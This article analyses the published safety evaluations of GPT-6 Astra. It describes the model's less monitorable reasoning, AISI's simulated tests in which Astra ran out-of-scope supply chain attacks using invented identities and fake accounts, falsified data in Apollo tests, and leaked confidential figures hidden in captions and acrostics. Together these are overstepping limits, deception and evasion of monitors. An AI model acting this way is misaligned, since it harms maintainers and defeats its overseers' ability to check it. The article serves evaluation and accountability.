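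The launch page attributes the finding to tests in which Astra was explicitly told to evade monitoring. The system card reports that in tests with no such instruction, Astra's written reasoning was also less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes less and more often writes almost nothing. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions still did worse on Astra overall.

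This weakens the comparison on Codex tasks, because OpenAI judged misbehavior there from the model's reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed some misbehavior, which may explain part of the drop from 73 flags to 34. The effect is probably limited for the most serious cases, because OpenAI finds that highly destructive behavior is usually obvious from the actions alone. In one sabotage test, a monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of Astra's attempts. Subtler misbehavior, such as deliberately doing poor work, is harder to detect without the reasoning.

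OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The LessWrong commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* mostly accepts OpenAI's safety claims but doubts its explanation for why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. It suggests the cause may be recurrent depth, a new technique that lets a model do more of its computation without writing anything down. Outsiders can't settle this without access to the model. The trend matters more to a buyer than its cause, because a company that supervises agents by reading their reasoning would be able to supervise Astra less effectively than Sol.

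### What AISI found

A result from AISI's pre-release tests of Astra seems to contradict the honeypot row. A supply chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people's programs depend on. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed such an attack on a target outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

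The ranking is therefore the reverse of OpenAI's, but the conditions differ:

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden opportunity | Software planted near the task | Open-source projects on the internet |
| Environment | Working services | Responses written by other AI models |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Cyber classifiers off |
| What counts | A substantial attack | A completed attack |
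| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 29.2% |

Both results can be correct, because a model that avoids a planted server may still attack an open-source project. AISI's measure also depends on both willingness and skill, since a complete supply chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model may try and fail. That could explain some of Sol's lower rate, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra also had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general.

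Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the two percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.006.

A more serious doubt is whether Astra believed that the internet was real. AISI used AI models to simulate every tool and website, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence about real work. AISI considers this the main limitation of the test. But a model that attacks anything it believes is fake is dangerous whenever it is mistaken. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then took real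 actions outside their scope.

The wording of the task greatly affected how often Astra misbehaved. In AISI's first results, which appear in the system card, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly. (The later figure of 29.2% is higher than either, presumably because AISI had changed the test or the way it counted.) Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A company that uses Astra would do well to state the limits of each task explicitly and have a person answer its requests for permission.

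The launch page doesn't mention any of this, though OpenAI published AISI's early findings in the system card the same day. The security company Socket put the findings in the headline of its launch coverage, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

AISI compared only OpenAI models here, so its figures don't show that Claude is safer. An October AISI blog post examines why Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply chain attack during the institute's testing. In July, AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action. Sol's rate on those tests was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Sol's published rates of overstepping its limits range from well under 1% to 64%, depending on the test, so one number can't describe how well a model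 respects its limits.

### The release that didn't happen

Safety tests can also stop a launch. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

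A capability ranking doesn't show this event. GPT-6.1 Astra may well have scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on every benchmark, but it never appeared in a launch table. Launch tables contain only models that passed their developer's safety tests or that their developer released anyway, so a row of good safety scores is less surprising than it looks.

To learn more from the case, outsiders would need to know which test GPT-6.1 failed, how often, and what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted. GPT-6 Astra also had problems with scope in AISI's simulations, but OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. GPT-6.1 may have been worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents. A reader judging GPT-6.2 Astra should look for its result on the test that stopped GPT-6.1, because a general claim of better alignment wouldn't show that OpenAI had fixed that problem.

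### How often developers publish safety results

OpenAI's system card for Astra is unusually long, and other developers often report less. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, for coverage of seven topics, including bias, privacy, harmful content and environmental cost. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined for bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously.

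Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where the training data came from or what the model cost to build. Developers told the researchers in interviews that they give such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helps sell the product or a rule requires it.

The study leaves out the dangers that feature most in Astra's system card, such as biological weapons, and so excludes the joint evaluations by AISI, METR and Apollo Research. A developer could therefore do poorly on the study's seven topics and still test thoroughly for hacking ability. Other surveys are consistent with the study's findings, however. The study cites Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as earlier evidence that reporting was fragmented. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, fell from 58 to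 40 in the 2025 edition.

More disclosure would help only if the tests measured safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined models' scores on standard capability tests into one number and compared it with their scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on several safety benchmarks, including ones on truthfulness and ethics, rose almost in step with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only making its model more capable. The models in that study are now old, but it is still worth asking whether any safety row reflects more than general capability. Astra's improvement on OpenAI's hallucination test could come largely from greater ability. The honeypot result is harder to explain that way, because a more capable model would also have been better at attacking the planted software.

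### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a report with each new model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They send assessments of models they use only internally to a state office and don't have to publish them.

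New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards, and normally have to involve independent evaluators. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

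These rules make it harder for a company to release a leading model with no safety information. They don't require it to run any particular test, compare its model with rivals, or put the results where buyers will see them. OpenAI could comply with all three and still leave monitorability out of the launch table. Full transcripts and most details of failed tests also stay private unless the developer or an outside evaluator publishes them.

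### Objections to pairing the two

Safety tests are less mature than capability tests, so putting their results side by side arguably gives the safety results more authority than they deserve. OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests within three weeks of Astra's launch. In one monitoring test, Astra scored better than Sol because it was worse at hiding leaks. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous code comments, while Sol hid them in picture captions and the first letters of sentences. A reader who saw only the score would have misjudged Astra's intentions. That is a good reason to publish the test conditions and examples with the score, but not to omit the score, since capability tests with serious faults have appeared in launch tables for years.

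The objection that models recognize tests, and may behave better because of it, is harder to answer. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because of its awareness of being tested. OpenAI's system card compares such results to those from contaminated tests, aptly, since in both cases the model has information it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

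Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its awareness, and Astra writes down less than its predecessors did.

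Some people also worry that detailed safety results could help attackers, and a full record of how Astra broke into Zero Energy might. But to judge the risk, readers mostly need the success rate, the cost, the safeguards in place and the version tested, none of which explains how to break in. OpenAI took this approach with the two previously unknown vulnerabilities that Astra found during ExploitBench. It announced that they existed and sent the details to the software's maintainers.

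Good safety scores can create false confidence. A buyer who sees 0.0% against 48.2% can easily mistake the result for a guarantee, and might give the model more access than it should have. The risk is greatest when a developer shows only its best rows. Buyers would have had a much better idea of how closely to supervise Astra if OpenAI had placed three other results directly below the 0.0%: the 19% for going around barriers, the 60.9% for the model's control over its written reasoning, and AISI's early 12.0%.
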